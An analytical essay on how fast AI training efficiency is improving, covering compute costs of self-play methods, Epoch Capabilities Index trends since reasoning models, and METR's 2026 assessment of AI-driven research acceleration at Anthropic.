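None of the self-play papers discussed here reports how much compute two methods need to reach the same score. A rough calculation for SPIRAL shows why comparing it with pre-training would be misleading. Liu and colleagues trained for 400 steps with 128 samples per step. If a sample is about 350 tokens, the model generated about 18 million tokens. Assuming two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to train on it, a 4-billion-parameter model would need about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Pre-training the same model on just 20 tokens per parameter would take over 3,000 times as much.

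The ten-point gain from so little compute overstates how much SPIRAL improves efficiency, because most of these models had no post-training to begin with, and other methods that use little compute would also have improved them. When Liu and colleagues applied SPIRAL to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1, its average rose by only 1.4 points. A fairer comparison is with reinforcement learning on human-written problems.

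Self-play needs extra compute in that comparison. Suppose a solution takes 1,000 tokens, a proposed task takes 500, and half of the proposals fail the checks. For a model with N parameters, generating and training on eight attempts at a ready-made problem takes 64,000N operations. Self-play adds 8,000N for writing and training on the two proposals needed to get one valid task. If the system makes eight more attempts only to measure the task's difficulty, these add 16,000N. The total is then 88,000N, so the model would have to learn about 1.4 times as much from each self-play task to learn as much per operation.

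The overhead can be larger in practice. R-Zero's Solver generates 80,000 answers to filter and label the questions for each round. R-Diverse uses a separate 7-billion-parameter model to translate questions into programs, even when the model being trained has only 4 billion parameters.

*SWE-growth* comes closest to a proper account of the resources used. It reports 364 attempts to create bugs, 110 repair attempts by the teacher, and 57 million tokens that the teacher read or wrote. Training took 38.6 minutes, compared with 41.4 for Self-play SWE-RL with a teacher added, so a longer run cannot explain any advantage over that version. But the comparison is between two kinds of self-play, so it does not show how much compute either would need to match a model trained on human-made tasks.

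A direct test would train three copies of the same model, one by self-play, one on human-written problems, and one on problems from a model that isn't trained to write better ones. All three would use the same checking program, and the researchers would put equal effort into tuning each one's settings. They would count every operation, including those used for rejected tasks, difficulty measurements and any helper models. They could then calculate the compute-equivalent gain of self-play over human-written problems at each score.

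The runs would have to continue until scores levelled off, because a method that improves scores faster at first may reach a lower final score. The researchers would also need to record answer length, test the models on unrelated subjects, and repeat the experiment with larger models and with models that have already had reasoning training. If the efficiency gain stayed near a factor of one, self-play would save the expense of human-written problems but not compute. If the gain grew with model size, self-play could keep raising efficiency as training runs became larger, even without further improvements to the method.

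## The observed pace since reasoning models appeared

If reasoning training sped up efficiency gains, models released since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1-preview, should have improved faster than their extra compute explains. Benchmark scores started to rise faster around that time. It is much harder to tell how much of the speed-up came from efficiency, because companies also began to spend more on reinforcement learning, longer answers and data.

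### A faster rise in capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues developed. The units are arbitrary, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another. Earlier scores can also change by a few points when Epoch AI adds new models and tests.

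Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, an increase in pace of roughly 90 percent. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up by 40 percent from October 2024. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 to measure the earlier pace, but it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. This makes the size of the speed-up less certain than its direction.

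The estimated date of the change, April 2024, is five months before o1-preview's release, but this doesn't rule out o1-preview as the cause, because too few models set records each year to date the change to the month. In a separate analysis of data from 2023 onward, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. For three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models made a one-time jump, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

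In a later update, Epoch AI put the rise since o1-preview at a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. That difference probably overstates the effect of reasoning training, since leading companies had little incentive to keep putting their best data and methods into models without it.

The newest scores are slightly above the trend of 14 points a year. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5 after 13 months, which is almost exactly on trend. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 was at 174 on Globaia's chart, a gain of 8 points in two months, when the trend would add only about 2. One release is too little to establish a faster pace, and a recalculation of the index could account for part of the difference.

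### What the extra points are worth in compute

Converting points into efficiency requires knowing how many points a tenfold increase in effective compute adds. Cunningham and colleagues use 15. The slope that Ho, Denain and colleagues found within the Llama families gives about 10, if their scale is matched to the ECI using the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The table shows the efficiency gain each value implies if training compute grew 4.5× a year throughout.

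| Rise in the best score | Points per tenfold increase | Growth in effective compute | Implied efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year | 15 | 3.4× a year | 0.8× a year |
| 15 points a year | 15 | 10× a year | 2.2× a year |
| 8 points a year | 10 | 6.3× a year | 1.4× a year |
| 15 points a year | 10 | 32× a year | 7.0× a year |

On either assumption, the additional 7 points a year require effective compute to grow 3 to 5 times faster each year. The level is much less certain. A gain of 0.8× would mean that methods got worse before 2024. That is not credible, so at least one assumption in that row must be wrong.

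The calculation also counts as efficiency any gains from factors that the compute figure leaves out. Reinforcement learning grew from about 1 percent of pre-training compute to a comparable amount at some companies, which doubles total training compute once. Longer answers could matter more. By the exchange rate given earlier, writing 30 times as many tokens is worth 5 to 30 times more pre-training compute. If companies phased in that increase over two years, it would be worth 2.2× to 5.5× a year, about as much as the whole speed-up. But later reasoning models needed fewer tokens than o1 for the same score, so at least some of the improvement did not depend on longer answers.

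Data spending rose as well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning. Efficiency gains that depend on ever-larger purchases of data may slow when budgets grow more slowly. So far, rising revenue has given budgets room to grow. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts revenue growth at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and an annualised 8× in 2026.

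Even a temporary speed-up would leave models permanently ahead. *METR Time Horizons* considers a scenario in which time horizons doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, then returned to the older rate of every 7 months. They would remain about ten times as long as under the older trend, a lead of roughly two years at that rate. The essay adds that companies achieved the speed-up without raising their compute costs any faster than before. In this scenario, efficiency would make a large one-time gain, but its long-term growth rate would not change.

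### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Total training compute can hide a change in how a company uses that compute. In September 2025, Edelman, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

As an invented example, suppose an older model used 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for post-training, while a newer one with the same scores used 20 for each. Efficiency improved fivefold if we count only pre-training, but 2.5× if we count both stages. Neither figure shows the 20-fold rise in post-training compute or includes the compute used in experiments to find a good post-training recipe. That omitted compute could be large, since an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts final training runs at only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

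GPT-4.5 is also a poor baseline. Mertens and colleagues found that it used compute inefficiently by OpenAI's own standards, so measuring from it makes progress look faster. A company can move from almost no post-training to a great deal of it only once. Edelman and colleagues expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Estimates from inside and outside the companies

People at the leading companies know how much compute their training runs used, but they have published little to support their estimates. Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year comes from a 2025 essay quoted in Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Amodei counts "compute multipliers", which are roughly compute-equivalent gains measured in dollars. He writes that every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and occasionally very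 large ones of about 10×. One medium and four small multipliers would give about 4× if they combine fully.

Amodei thinks the pace has probably risen a lot since 2020, when his team estimated 1.68× a year. That number matches the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition, so the comparison is between two different kinds of model and is weak evidence that progress in language models has sped up.

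Byrnes takes Amodei to mean that efficiency improved at least 3,000-fold over seven years, and he cannot find enough known improvements to explain that. Some readers suggested that Amodei meant only the current rate and that earlier progress was slower. If so, Amodei's guess would support the view that progress has sped up, but Byrnes does not think the passage can be read that way.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes another estimate, of 3× a year from post-training alone. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic calls it informal and gives no reasoning. Multiplying it by the usual 3× for pre-training would give 9× a year, but would double-count any improvement that helps both stages. Anson Ho's very uncertain guess in Epoch AI's essay is close to this, at 10× a year, though he did not calculate it this way. He says there is too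 little public data on post-training compute to work out a reliable trend.

### How much AI research AI now does

Reasoning training could raise the pace in several ways, and faster research is the one most likely to last. Companies began to publish measurements of it in 2026. Anthropic divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and used Claude to rate how much of each task AI did, from 0 for none to 5 for full automation. Globaia reports that the share of work Claude led rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Claude did none of the work entirely by itself, and "led" means that it took a broad request and did most of the task before a person approved the result.

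Anthropic compared these ratings with its employees' own. They matched exactly 59 percent of the time and were within one level 97 percent of the time. Two employees rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 percent of the time, so the scale is somewhat subjective.

If Claude did its 26 percent of the tasks instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helped with most of the remaining tasks, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

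Counts of code raise a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. As a simple illustration, if output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, with everything else held fixed, eight times as much code doubles output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

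The public evidence on OpenAI is more limited. For Epoch AI, Jaeho Lee and Kwa examined the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. On about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025, Codex contributors merged code that would take very high effort. A year later, the share was about 8 percent. This suggests that AI helped with difficult programming, but Codex is a product, and faster work on it doesn't necessarily mean faster discovery of training methods.

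### Anthropic's own pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct test so far of whether this help speeds up progress. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though they give it access to their models. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on compute, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

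METR used Anthropic's version of the ECI. Before October 2025, the company's models improved by about 15 points a year on this index, and since then by about 29. The result depends on which models one includes and how one analyses the benchmarks:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, released and internal | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
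| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7× |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, plausibly 1.3× to 3× |

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights the 1.4× figure as a limitation. There are two possible explanations for it. Anthropic may have been behind its competitors in 2025, in which case part of its rapid improvement was catching up. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make their later improvement look too small.

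The finding seems to conflict with Epoch AI's steady 14 points a year. But Epoch AI scores models after their release, while METR included three that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026 but not yet released. The two indexes may also weight subjects differently, which matters because progress is uneven across subjects. On Epoch AI's separate indexes, for example, GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics but is behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

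METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That leaves better algorithms, better data or longer reasoning, so the acceleration is stronger evidence of faster efficiency gains than the public trend. Because each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points, doubling the pace in points squares the yearly factor. At 15 points per tenfold increase, a rise from 15 to 29 points a year means effective compute grows 86× a year instead of 10×. If training compute grew 4.5× a year in both periods, the efficiency gain would rise from 2.2× to 19× a year. With the lower estimate of a 1.4-fold acceleration, it would rise to only 5.6× a year. These conversions are rough and assume that Anthropic's index works on the same scale as Epoch AI's.

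The index may exaggerate the improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to check, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes in its summary of METR's caveats. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

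### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The estimate is a judgement based partly on evidence that METR could not publish, and no experiment compared similar research teams with and without AI.

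Employees' estimates are far higher. In informal polls, those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight. People answered quickly, and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May 2026 METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

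AI still contributed mainly by assisting researchers. METR was told that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. AI's contribution is consistent with the finding by Cunningham and colleagues that the feedback from AI to AI research is too weak to sustain an acceleration, because weaker feedback can still add to progress. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the researchers behind that paper, also worked on METR's assessment.

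Anthropic's public position changed within three months. Its policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have at the earlier rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. In August 2026, Anthropic's risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". The company was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had since become a key reason the faster pace continued.

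METR disputed part of this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

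*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and Anthropic has not published enough of its reasoning for others to assess it.

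### A single jump or a continuing acceleration

Twelve months of faster progress could be the start of a lasting change or the result of a single large improvement. Anthropic's models would have finished the year in the same place if they had gained 14 points all at once and otherwise improved at the old rate. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with little other change in the trend. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continued to improve at the faster rate. That is evidence against a single jump, but it comes from three models at one company, measured over a few months.

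Forecasts for 2027 differ greatly depending on what explains the current pace. Globaia describes an analysis by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that three months earlier had put the chance of a pace this fast below 4 percent. If the current pace holds, 2027 will bring roughly two years of progress at the older rate. If each improvement speeds up the next, it will bring four to five years of progress, according to the group's model. Writers at another group, Scheme, point out that METR's report is not enough to tell which of the two is happening. They also consider that the jump may have come from one larger training run, with an underlying speed-up of only 1.2× to 1.5×.

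METR found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion. Its view of these limits changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. A clearer test would be whether Anthropic's models keep improving by at least 29 points a year while the company's training compute grows no faster than before.
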